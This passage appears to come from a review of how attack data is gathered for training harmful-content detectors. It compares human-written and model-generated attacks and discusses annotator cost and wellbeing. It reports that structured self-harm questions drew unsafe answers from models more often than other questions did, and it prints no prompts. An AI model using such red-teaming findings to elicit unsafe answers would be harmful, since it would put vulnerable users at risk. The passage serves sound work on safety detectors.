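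Models can produce far more text than people can, but they depend heavily on what people give them. GPT-3 imitated sentences that researchers had selected, and the guard developers supplied keywords, technical terms or policies. With enough guidance, generated attacks can be more effective than human ones. In *NodeSyn* (2026), a small set of carefully structured questions about self-harm drew unsafe answers from models more often than human-written questions or ordinary generated ones did (p < 0.0001). The experiment did not test whether the questions would make good training data for a detector.

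None of these studies trained the same detector on equal numbers of human and generated attacks and then tested it on real traffic.

Attacks written by people are expensive and can be distressing to write. Vidgen and colleagues employed 20 annotators at £16 an hour, about 50% above the local living wage, and met daily with those who were working. All the annotators had seen other people suffer online abuse, and 55% had suffered it themselves. The team stayed small partly because the annotators needed training and protection, and its small size made the data less varied. Checking the posts exposed more people to them. In the second round, three to five colleagues read each original post that had fooled the detector.

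Generating the attacks with a model reduces this work but doesn't remove it. Hartvigsen and colleagues still had to read GPT-3's output to choose good examples, and 156 people rated the 792 test statements. If people check only a sample, they avoid reading most of the dataset, but many of the wrong labels remain.
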